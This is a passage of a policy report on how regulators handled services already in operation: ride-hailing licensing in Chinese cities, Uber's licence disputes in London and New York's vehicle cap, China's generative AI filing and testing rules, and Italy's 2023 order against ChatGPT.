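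Hangzhou has been more persistent. It set out to remove the unlicensed cars already working, admit no new ones and keep the number at zero. Officials use trip data to identify suspicious cars and collect evidence on the street. They inspect platforms whose compliance is too low every month and publish the names of the worst offenders every quarter. A platform can lose its permit in serious cases. Hangzhou ranked first among major cities 11 times after January 2023, according to Zhejiang's transport department. The province aimed for more than 85% compliance for cars and drivers by 2025.

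Hangzhou makes the permit a condition of the platform's business, so the company has to deal with unlicensed drivers itself. This approach works better once there are enough licensed cars. China had 1.33 million of them in June 2021 and twice as many by late 2023, which made removing an unlicensed car less disruptive. Shanghai began its own campaign in August 2026, when officials called in the heads of 24 platforms to discuss the number of cars, prices and data, Internet Info Agency reported. The city climbed from 32nd to 28th in the compliance rankings between May and September, but part of that rise came before the campaign.

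### Still interim after ten years

The government has amended the measures twice and kept "interim" in the title. The 2019 amendment removed one document from the application process for foreign-owned companies. According to the South China Morning Post, the November 2022 amendment cut fines from 10,000–30,000 yuan to 200–2,000 yuan for drivers without permits and 3,000–10,000 yuan for cars without permits. It also ended fines for drivers who had permits but failed to carry them. Drivers caught without either permit now face smaller fines, so enforcement depends even more on pressure on the platforms.

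Cities have made the larger changes by relaxing the conditions that kept existing drivers out. A legislative review in 2020 found that requiring taxi drivers to have local household registration conflicted with the national policy of letting workers move freely. Taizhou, in Jiangsu province, cited that finding when it proposed to stop requiring drivers to have local registration or a residence permit. According to Internet Info Agency, Nanjing dropped the same condition in February 2026 and began to accept used cars up to two years old, where before it had accepted only new ones.

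Such changes can raise compliance without taking drivers off the road, because some people who were working illegally can now apply for a permit. They may also bring in more drivers than the market can support. In Shantou, the average ride-hailing car earned about 236 yuan a day in early 2026, and the city advised people to study the market before joining it. Draft rules in Jingdezhen, published in May 2026 and based on the same interim measures, would have the city monitor and adjust the number of ride-hailing cars.

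## Uber in London and New York: short licences and a cap on cars

London and New York already licensed private-hire cars and their drivers when Uber arrived, so neither city faced the millions of illegal trips that Chinese regulators did. Uber never stopped operating in either city, but both imposed limits. London's regulator twice refused to renew Uber's licence, and the courts then granted short, conditional ones. New York let existing cars keep operating but stopped licensing most new ones.

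### Two refusals, two appeals

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, issues separate licences for private-hire drivers, their cars and the operators that accept bookings. An operator must be a "fit and proper person", and its licence normally lasts five years. TfL can grant a shorter licence, attach conditions, or suspend or revoke a licence. An operator can keep working until its appeal ends, unless TfL makes the suspension or revocation immediate to protect the public. Uber's general manager in Britain set out these rules for the court in *First Witness Statement of Thomas Elvidge* (2018).

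Uber received a five-year licence in May 2012. The number of drivers using its app in London grew from 300 that year to 48,000 in 2018, according to Logistics Manager's *Uber put on probation*.

On September 22, 2017, TfL refused to issue Uber a new licence. It said that Uber had given misleading information about how it took bookings, that companies in the Uber group had used software called Greyball to evade regulators and police elsewhere, and that Uber had disregarded public safety (Brick Court Chambers' *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018)). Uber appealed in October and kept operating.

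By the June 2018 hearing, Uber had conceded that the refusal was correct, ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London* reported. In its *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018), Uber asked for only a short probationary licence with extra conditions. Chief Magistrate Emma Arbuthnot granted it a 15-month licence. She called its past behaviour "gung-ho" and said the company had tried to whip up public outcry after the refusal, according to HuffPost UK's *Uber 'On Probation' After Winning 15-Month Licence In London*.

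When that licence ran out in September 2019, TfL granted another for two months while it sought more information. Florence Eshalomi, who chaired the London Assembly's transport committee, called this a "non-decision" in the Assembly's *Uber Licence extension* (2019) and asked what TfL would learn that it had not learned in 15 months. On November 25, TfL again refused Uber a new licence. Uber appealed, and a court restored its licence on September 28, 2020. In total, Uber operated for about 19 months without a current licence during its two appeals.

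### Other people's accounts

The main finding behind the 2019 refusal was that a change to Uber's systems had let unauthorised people put their photographs on other drivers' accounts. A passenger who compared the photograph in the app with the person at the wheel saw a match, even though the account belonged to somebody else.

Between August 2018 and January 2019, 24 people used accounts this way and made 14,788 trips, or about 616 each, according to the judgment of Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020). An earlier article in The Conversation, *Uber's troubles in London are nothing compared to the bigger picture*, put the number of drivers at 43. None of the trips had valid insurance, and TfL had previously revoked one driver's licence, according to Transport for London's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019). The fraud affected a tiny share of the millions of trips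 Uber's drivers made in London each month, but it defeated the check that passengers could make for themselves.

Uber was slow to understand the problem. In November 2018 it found a man's photograph on a woman's account, dismissed the driver, changed the software and thought it had fixed the fault. More cases appeared in February and March 2019, and Uber's board first heard of the fraud on March 25. Engineers had assumed the fault affected only one version of the app, so an audit missed 13 drivers. James Heywood, a regional manager, told the court this was "a disaster". In May, Uber gave TfL the impression that it had solved the problem while it was still investigating.

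TfL also found that dismissed and suspended drivers had been able to open new accounts, and that twelve drivers had worked without the right insurance in 2018. Two of the twelve had taken more than 1,400 bookings. Uber was convicted over those two drivers in 2019, and had already been convicted of the same kind of offence in 2014.

### Why the court restored the licence

By law, the court had to decide whether Uber was fit to hold a licence at the time of the hearing. It did not have to decide whether TfL had been right in November 2019, so the company had ten months to repair its record.

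Uber used the time mainly to change how it tested and released software. Cognizant, a consultancy that TfL had hired, had rated these processes below the expected standard. Uber added software tools, more testing and faster escalation of problems. It hired KPMG to check the work, and TfL hired PA Consulting. Both firms rated the new processes "Level 3", meaning Uber had standardised and documented them, and PA considered them good enough to minimise the risk of breaches. TfL agreed that Uber had fixed the shortcomings, but its licensing director, Helen Chapman, wanted more time to see whether the changes would last.

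Judge Tanweer Ikram also gave weight to a fall in regulatory breaches, from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020. That comparison overstates Uber's improvement, because far fewer people were travelling during London's lockdown in the later quarter. Breaches per trip would be a better measure, but the judgment does not include them.

The judge found that Uber had mishandled the photo fraud but had not tried to cover it up. He blamed "misplaced optimism" for its false reassurance to TfL. He also considered what had emerged since the refusal, including an audit showing that three drivers had kept working after complaints of sexual misconduct in 2016 and 2017. He accepted that Uber had fixed that problem too. He thought a company could be fit to hold a licence without being perfect, and that Uber's managers and board had shown they understood their failures. He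 granted an 18-month licence with conditions and ordered Uber to pay TfL's costs of £374,770.

Local Government Lawyer's *Uber and the fit and proper person test* objected that Uber had committed serious breaches while on probation. The objection has force, because a company that can fix its failures before the next hearing and get another licence has less reason to prevent them. The judge's approach is still reasonable if a licence is meant to protect future passengers, and past breaches can be punished through prosecution.

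TfL itself granted the next licence, for 30 months, in March 2022, The Independent reported. It granted another 30-month licence in September 2024, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024). Uber has not received a five-year licence since 2012.

### What the threat changed

The table lists the main changes Uber made after each decision.

| Decision | Changes that followed |
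|---|---|
| September 2017: TfL refuses a licence | By June 2018, new arrangements for reporting crimes to the police, limits on drivers' hours and 24-hour telephone support |
| June 2018: court grants 15 months | Independently verified reports every six months; immediate suspension of drivers suspected of document fraud; a programme to eliminate breaches, from February 2019 |
| September 2019: TfL grants two months | Stricter handling of complaints that the driver did not match the photograph, from October 2019 |
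| November 2019: TfL refuses a licence | New controls on software changes; by September 2020, at least four manual checks of each driver's documents |

The independent reports clearly came from the licensing process, because the court made them a condition. The software controls are almost as clearly linked to it. Uber's chair, Laurel Powers-Freeling, told the court that Cognizant's review had sped up the improvements and conceded that some of Uber's changes were reactions to TfL.

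The changes of 2017 and 2018 are harder to attribute. Transport for London's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* credits its refusal with improving Uber's culture and governance, and Sadiq Khan said the refusal had forced Uber to overhaul how it operated (Mayor of London, 2018). However, Elvidge wrote of "a combination of factors", and Uber also faced criticism elsewhere, including over a 2016 data breach. The refusal probably brought the safety measures forward, but Uber might have adopted some of them anyway.

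The link between TfL's pressure and Uber's improvements is weakest for the measures of late 2018 and early 2019. Uber's board ordered the suspensions, and the programme to eliminate breaches started nine months before TfL's second refusal. Uber was on probation by then and knew it would have to apply for a licence again, but the judge did not think it had improved only in response to crises or TfL's demands.

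London gives some support to the common claim that a regulator cannot credibly threaten to remove a service that millions of people use. About three million Londoners used Uber and 45,000 drivers worked through it, and its service never stopped, even for a day. TfL said that passengers were at risk but, unlike California's DMV with Cruise, never used its power to stop the company immediately.

Yet a threat can work without being certain. If Uber had valued its London business at £1 billion and seen a 5% chance of losing an appeal, removing that risk would have been worth up to £50 million. Uber's conduct fits this reasoning. It conceded that the refusal was right and asked for a short licence, which a company confident of keeping its licence would have had little reason to do.

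Removal was also more practical in London than in China's cities. Uber's drivers and their cars had their own TfL licences, so if Uber had closed, the drivers could have taken bookings from rivals such as Bolt and Addison Lee. Passengers would have faced disruption but would not have lost all of those drivers.

The threat of losing its licence still did not stop the photo fraud at Uber, which began within about two months of the first court ruling. The threat worked better at making Uber fix failures than at preventing them. Uber faces it again each time a short licence expires, and the current one expires in March 2027.

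### New York stops issuing licences

New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, which took nothing from existing drivers. Mayor Bill de Blasio had proposed a cap in 2015 but dropped it when the companies pushed back, according to Axios' *NYC votes to cap ride-hailing cars and set minimum driver wage* (2018). By 2018 the streets were more crowded and drivers' incomes had fallen. A later city study found that drivers spent more than 40% of their working time without a passenger because the companies had put so many cars on the road to keep waits short.

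In August 2018 New York paused new licences for for-hire vehicles, a category that includes Uber and Lyft cars and traditional car services but not yellow taxis. Anyone who had a licence could keep it. The pause was meant to last a year, but the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission has kept extending it.

The commission kept issuing licences for wheelchair-accessible cars. Until August 2023, its rules also exempted drivers who had signed a lease-to-buy deal before the law took effect (New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, 2022). Electric cars were exempt between 2019 and 2021 and again for a few weeks in 2023.

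| Date | Licensed for-hire vehicles | Electric cars among them |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 120,126 | not reported |
| February 2023 | 95,396 | 1,125 |
| February 2024 | 107,636 | more than 9,500 |
| February 2025 | 105,487 | 12,415 |
| February 2026 | 103,618 | 13,115 |

The fleet grew at first because the commission was still processing a backlog of applications, which added about 5,000 cars in the first year, according to the New York Taxi Workers Alliance's *NYTWA Comments on TLC Proposed Rulemaking* (2019). The pandemic caused much of the later fall, as passenger numbers fell sharply and many owners let their licences lapse. The pause then kept others from replacing them as passengers returned. In the six months to January 2023, 2,525 licences expired and the commission issued 1,192, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2023 For-Hire Vehicle License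 Review* (2023).

The count also overstates how many cars were working. In January 2023, 20,843 licensed cars, about one in five, made no trips. Some of their owners had probably left the trade but kept a licence they might never be able to get again.

Exempting old equipment from new rules can keep it in use for longer, as happened with American power stations. New York's exemption belongs to the licence, so an owner can replace the car and keep the licence. In the year to January 2026, owners converted 959 licences from petrol to electric cars. The pause therefore gave nobody a reason to keep an old car running, though it did give existing owners a scarce licence to rent out.

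### Rents and newcomers

A driver without a licensed car could still work by renting one. In 2023, rents typically exceeded $400 a week, including insurance, maintenance and the licence. Uber and Lyft drivers grossed $1,000 to $1,300 a week, so rent was typically at least 31% to 40% of their gross earnings. It is unclear how much of the rent was due to the pause, because the commission's reviews do not separate the price of the licence from that of the car, and those from 2023 to 2026 give no rents from before the pause.

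Events in late 2023 suggest that drivers valued licences highly. On October 19 the commission reopened applications for electric cars, expecting the industry could absorb them. Opponents sued, and on November 8 a court told the commission to stop accepting applications at 9 am on November 13. Thousands of people applied in those few days, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2024 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2024). In all, the commission received about 9,700 applications and issued about 8,100 licences, 93% of them to individual drivers (citymeetings.nyc's *Implementation and impact of the Green Rides EV for-hire vehicle license program* (2024)).

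The court's order, meant to limit new cars, thus helped cause a rush. Drivers who got in benefited. Abdulai Barrie, who bought an electric Toyota that November, told Gothamist that he earned slightly more now that he no longer rented a car by the week (*Why Teslas are suddenly dominating NYC Ubers and Lyfts*).

People who wanted to start driving had a harder time. The pause applied to cars rather than drivers, and in 2018 Uber planned to get around it by asking drivers to share cars, CNN (2018) reported. At the end of 2025 the city had 179,670 licensed taxi and for-hire drivers and about 118,000 vehicles for them, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Van Hailin'*. The pause is not the only barrier, because Uber has also limited new driver sign-ups and kept a waiting list since April 2023. It mainly blames the commission's rules on utilisation, the share of their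 time drivers spend with passengers.

The wheelchair exception changed the fleet more steadily than the exception for electric cars. New York City had 579 active wheelchair-accessible for-hire vehicles in June 2019. From August 2022 to January 2026 the commission issued about 7,000 new licences for them, and in the last of those years they made up 97% of all new licences. In May 2019, Uber and Lyft took longer than 15 minutes to serve about half of the passengers who asked for an accessible car. By December 2023 they served more than 96% within 15 minutes. The city also began setting waiting-time requirements in 2019, so the exception accounts for only part of the improvement.

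To get more electric cars on the road, New York now relies more on a requirement that covers Uber's and Lyft's existing service. The companies must send 25% of their trips in 2026 to electric or wheelchair-accessible cars, and all trips by 2030. The electric fleet grew by 700 cars in the year to February 2026, even though the commission issued no new electric-only licences.

### Traffic barely moved

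In June 2019 the mayor said that extending the pause and limiting how long cars could cruise empty in Manhattan would together raise evening rush-hour speeds by up to 10% (100 Percent Bronx's *Mayor de Blasio Announces Extending FHV Caps to Protect Hardworking Drivers* (2019)). Speeds in Midtown rose in 2020, when the pandemic emptied the streets, but by autumn 2022 they had fallen to their pre-pandemic lows. They stayed low through 2023, even though the city still had fewer licensed cars than in 2019.

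One reason is that a limit on cars does not limit trips. Uber and Lyft made 22.1 million trips in December 2025, compared with 20.6 million in January 2020. The average wait was 5.4 minutes in January 2026, within the range seen since 2018. Traffic might have been worse without the pause, because more cars could have been on the same streets, but the city has no comparison that could show by how much.

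Speeds improved more clearly after January 2025, when New York began charging vehicles to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. In the first year, speeds inside the zone rose 4.6% and the number of vehicles entering fell 11%, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). The Commission's *February 2025 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2025) reported that taxis and for-hire vehicles made up 36% of weekday entries in the first week. The charge is $1.50 on each Uber or Lyft trip in the zone, and it applies to cars that were on the road before 2018 as well as to new ones.

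## China's interim measures for generative AI

Companies in China were already testing chatbots on the public when the government began writing rules for generative AI. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Like the ride-hailing rules of 2016, they exempted no existing product, but regulators enforced them much sooner. Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store two weeks before the measures took effect, and the first eight approved services opened to everyone about two weeks after. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing that the measures require.

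### From the April draft to the July measures

The search company Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to people with invitation codes in March 2023, and other Chinese companies soon began similar tests. On April 11 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules. Ye (2023) reported for Reuters in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services* that the regulator wanted companies to submit security assessments before launching these services to the public. Seven ministries and agencies issued the final measures on July 10.

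The final text was much softer than the draft. The table compares Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
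| Research and internal use | Mentioned alongside public services | Excluded unless the public can use the service |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Effective steps to make output more accurate |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
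| Users' identity | Real identity required | No such article |
| Fines set by the measures | 10,000–100,000 yuan | None, though other laws' penalties apply |

The change on accuracy mattered most to companies already running a chatbot. Chatbots produce text that is likely to follow from what the user typed, and that text is sometimes false, so no developer could promise that every answer would be true. Under the draft, every chatbot in China would have broken the rules almost at once.

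The interim measures exclude research and internal use, which Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, listed among the main changes from the draft. This let a university train a model or a bank give its staff a chatbot without filing. The draft's Chinese wording had left it unclear whether a laboratory with no public users was covered. The exclusion also let a company without approval lawfully keep developing its product if it closed the service to the public.

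The government did not soften the political requirements. Providers are still responsible, as producers, for what their systems generate. The output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overturn the socialist system or damage the nation's image. The final measures also include an article on services from abroad that was not in the draft.

### How a service obtains its filing

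Article 17 covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from older internet rules and refers to services through which people can spread opinions or organise. In practice, regulators apply it to nearly every chatbot or image generator that the public can use, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Its pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. Some of their accounts suggest that regulators have also included products meant only for businesses.

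Such a service must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. The filing system dates from 2022, when China applied it to the algorithms that recommend videos and news. Companies could file up to ten working days after starting the service, so the system registered products already running. For generative AI, regulators added a much harder filing for the service itself, which companies must complete before launch. Lawyers call the combination "dual filing" (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*). The measures mention only the algorithm filing, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that for the service filing, "practice started first".

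Guangzhou's official guide sets out the steps for the harder filing. The company gets a form from the internet regulator's provincial office. It then tests its own service and assembles a security assessment report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, the rules its staff follow when labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts for officials, some with its extra content filters on and some with them off, so that officials can see what the model produces by itself.

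The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If the office is not satisfied, the company must correct its documents or adjust the model and resubmit. Once the office approves, the national regulator reviews the documents and the technology again. A company that passes receives a filing number, and one that fails has to start over.

An app that only passes its users' questions to a model another company has filed can take a shorter route called registration. Registration requires no security assessment report, and the local office handles it.

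### The test questions and the pass marks

The company's own assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard is recommended and does not bind companies by itself, but its introduction describes it as support for filing and registration. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

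The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to uses that need more care, such as medical information.

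The company has to write its own questions and update them at least once a month. Testers draw a random sample for each test.

| Test | Minimum questions written | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
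| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Because of the last test, a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. The questions the chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes, so the company has to train the model to give acceptable answers to them.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. A sample of 1,000 questions measures this fairly well, since a model that gave unsafe answers to 12% of the full question set would have at most about a 3% chance of passing by luck. By contrast, China's draft driver-assistance standard requires only one run of each track test. But the 90% mark is an average over all the risks. If 20 of a company's 2,000 questions concern harm to physical or mental health, the model could answer all 20 badly and lose only one percentage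 point.

Companies also write their own test questions, so a company can train its model on similar ones beforehand. The regulators' tests are a partial safeguard because companies do not know those questions in advance. The regulators do not publish what they test, so outsiders do not know the questions either.

A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it weekly.

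A filing describes a service at one moment, but companies often replace their models. After an important update, the standard requires the company to repeat the safety assessment in-house. The regulator's notice for September and October 2026 lists 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing. Companies must have updated far more than one existing service, so most updates probably go out without a new official review. This avoids the problem with exempt American power stations, whose owners had a reason not to improve them, but the original tests become less informative with each update.

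### What happened to chatbots already available

The measures contain no transition period. They apply to anyone who provides generative AI to the public, so a chatbot launched in June 2023 needed the same filing as one launched in September. Companies had 36 days' notice.

On August 1, 2023, before the measures took effect, Apple made the first removals, taking more than 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-like services off its Chinese store. One of them, ChatGAi Plus, had ranked ninth among paid apps, according to Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. Apple told developers that their apps included content that was illegal in China and that they needed a licence from the industry ministry. Although the new measures prompted the removals, Apple cited rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-made images, voices and text, that had been in force since January.

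Removing an app from a store stops new downloads and updates, but it doesn't delete the copies on people's phones. People who had already installed one of these apps could keep using it for as long as the developer kept the service running.

The removals affected apps differently. Spark, a chatbot by the speech-recognition company iFlytek, was back within 12 hours, and iFlytek said it had updated the app. Ernie Bot never left the store, although only people with invitation codes could use it. OpenCat, a well-reviewed app for using ChatGPT, stayed off the store. A person close to the regulators told a Chinese newspaper that the apps had fallen short on how they collected and used data and would take a long time to return, according to TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023).

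On August 31, Baidu and several rivals announced that they had approval. Jiang reported in *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public* that they dropped the "invite-only" and "beta testing" labels from their chatbots and opened them to everyone. The first group consisted of six companies (Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu AI and MiniMax) and two research bodies, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (China Daily, 2023).

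Labeling products as tests seems to have given companies an unofficial transition period. ByteDance began external tests of its chatbot, Doubao, on August 17, two days after the measures took effect and two weeks before the approvals, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*. The measures exempt services that the public cannot use, but no article exempts a service because it is in testing. Regulators evidently accepted limited tests by companies they expected to approve. A small developer whose app already had thousands of paying customers could not easily claim to be running a test.

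### Small developers and foreign models

The measures mostly hurt small developers who resold access to foreign models. A typical app sent the user's question to OpenAI's model, displayed the answer and charged a subscription. Its developer could not get through the filing by improving the app, because officials test the model, which the developer did not control. The developer could not use the shorter registration either, because it is only for apps that use a filed model. The developer could switch to a Chinese model once one had a filing, or leave the Chinese market.

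Article 20 covers services provided from outside mainland China. If one breaks Chinese law or the measures, the internet regulator notifies "relevant organs", which may take "technical measures and other necessary measures". In practice, this lets the authorities block the service. The article sets no fine, which would be hard to collect from a company with no business in China.

OpenAI has not tried to enter the market and has blocked access from China, so the authorities have mostly pursued intermediaries. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* reports that the internet regulator and local authorities punished several website operators in the first half of 2024 for selling access to ChatGPT. The market regulator has used competition law in a similar way. Digital Watch's *Fake DeepSeek and ChatGPT services draw penalties in China* reports that it penalised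 a Shanghai company that charged for conversations with a fake "official" Chinese version of ChatGPT on the messaging app WeChat.

People in China can still reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, and some users told Jiang in 2023 that they were happy to keep doing so. Foreign companies can also get products through the filing process. In November 2026, a completed filing extended Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, to iPads and laptops.

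### From 64 filed services to 1,245

The internet regulator publishes the number of services that have filed and of apps that have registered.

| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | not reported |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2024 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, which also counts 238 new filings that year, implying 64 by the end of 2023. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the June figures from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the latest figures from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

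Registrations are now growing faster than filings, with 224 apps registered and 133 services filed in September and October 2026. Most new entrants therefore build on someone else's model that has already been through the tests. Every live product must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, so users and app stores can check it.

The regulator counts only successful filings. A company that falls short adjusts its model and tries again, so hardly any application ends in a formal refusal, and some companies may keep reapplying for a long time. According to Bit Wise, the Chinese technology site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had filed. Many of the others may never have been meant for the public, since research institutions had developed 60 of the 305. The transport ministry can at least estimate what share of ride-hailing trips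 is legal, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for the chatbots that Chinese people use. The country had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025 (TMTPost's *Number of Generative AI Users in China Hits 602 Mln* (2026)).

Enforcement campaigns give some idea of how much gets past the filing system. From April to June 2025, regulators dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules (The Star, *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025). On April 30, 2026, they began a four-month campaign against AI-made disinformation and other abuses, in which they also checked whether large models were registered and how their makers reviewed safety (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026). By early July they had dealt with more than 14,000 illegal websites, apps and AI agents, closed 26,000 accounts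 and removed nine open-source datasets (MLex, *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup*, 2026). The investigation also involved large companies, including Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation*, 2026).

The 14,000 illegal products are nearly nine times the number that had filed or registered by the end of June. The comparison is rough because the campaign covered several kinds of violation, and some of the products may have had a filing but broken another rule. Still, thousands of AI products were evidently reaching the public before any official had looked at them. The larger total in 2026 may reflect a bigger problem, a wider campaign or more inspectors.

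### Companion chatbots

In 2026 China added rules for chatbots that act as friends, partners or carers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, which five agencies issued on April 10, took effect on July 15. They cover services that imitate a person's character and ways of thinking and talking to maintain a continuing emotional relationship with the user. The word "continuing" is in City-Yuwa's translation of the final text but not in the December 2025 draft's definition, so the final rules leave out more products that are merely friendly in tone. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes them as China's first rules aimed mainly at the danger that a human-like manner will manipulate people.

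Providers must carry out safety assessments, take steps against addiction and give extra protection to children and elderly people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules cover existing products because their scope depends on what a service does, not when it launched. A companion app from 2024 therefore had 96 days between the rules' publication and the day they took effect. The draft also required safety assessments for services with one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, so a popular older app would need one even if its developer changed nothing.

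The new rules have had little visible effect on the filing figures. The regulator's notice for September and October 2026 identified one companion service among the 133 that filed. Other companion apps may be relying on filings they obtained earlier as ordinary chatbots, or may still be waiting. It is too soon to tell whether the rules have reduced harm to users. Measuring this would require figures from before and after July 2026 on how long people spend with these apps and how they fare.

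### Safety check or speech control

Scholars disagree about how strict the filing is. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies now merely register their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators treat the process more like licensing because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The evidence favours Sheehan's view for well-known chatbots. Officials test the model before launch, companies may have to retrain it several times, and Baidu and its rivals restricted their chatbots until they were approved. The filing requirement clearly did not stop the thousands of small products in the enforcement campaigns from launching without approval.

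Critics also argue that the tests mainly control speech. Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else* (2023) describes how reporters from the news agency AFP asked Ernie Bot about taboo subjects shortly after it opened to the public, and it gave state-approved answers or refused to respond. All the insiders Bit Wise consulted expected the official tests to focus on political and other content controls. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that political requirements increasingly shape the design of AI systems.

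The national standard partly supports this view. Only three of the 31 risks are purely political: subversion, harm to national security or the country's image, and separatism. Many of the rest, such as privacy, discrimination and copyright, would appear in other countries' rules. But the standard requires at least 50 test questions for each of those three risks and only 20 for harm to a person's health. It has no separate category for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which Western developers test for in their most capable models. Chinese internet companies had censored their services long before 2023, so Ernie Bot would probably have avoided the same subjects even without a filing. The filing lets officials check the censorship before launch.

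The claim that the system favours large companies is also partly right. Preparing the questions, keyword lists and human checks costs much the same however many users a service has. If it cost one million yuan, a company with ten million users would pay 0.1 yuan per user, and one with 10,000 users would pay 100 yuan. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard. But the list of filed services is now far too long to include only large companies, and registration lets small developers enter the market cheaply. Their products then depend on a larger company's model and on its decisions about what the model may output.

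CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. No public figures compare how often filed and unfiled chatbots produce fraud, abuse or dangerous advice, so the effect of filing on those harms is unknown.

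## Countries that blocked a chatbot: ChatGPT in Italy, Grok in Southeast Asia

Some countries have acted against chatbots without having laws written for chatbots. In 2023, Italy used privacy law against ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew it from the country for four weeks. In 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and then the Philippines used their powers over online content to block Grok, xAI's chatbot, for between one and three weeks. Access returned in each country after the chatbot's owner made changes or promises. Italy later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court annulled the fine in March 2026.

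### An order about data

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by March 2023 it had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy. On March 20 a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, including up to 440 Italians. Press reports of the leak led Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, to examine the whole service.

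On March 30 the Garante's president issued an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which had applied since 2018. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision to fine OpenAI, lists four grounds for the order: OpenAI had not properly informed people whose data it collected, it had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. The Garante said the missing age checks had played a pivotal role, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023).

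The Garante's order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. It did not require anyone to block the website, but a chatbot can hardly work without processing what its users type, so OpenAI blocked Italian users itself. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. If OpenAI had ignored the order, it could have been fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

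The order raised no question of retroactivity because, as with a vehicle recall, the legal duty was older than the product. OpenAI argued that it had launched ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer service. It said it became subject to the GDPR only once Europeans adopted the service. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it processes personal data, however popular the service becomes. Accepting OpenAI's argument would have favoured companies that grow before checking which laws apply to them.

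### Nine conditions

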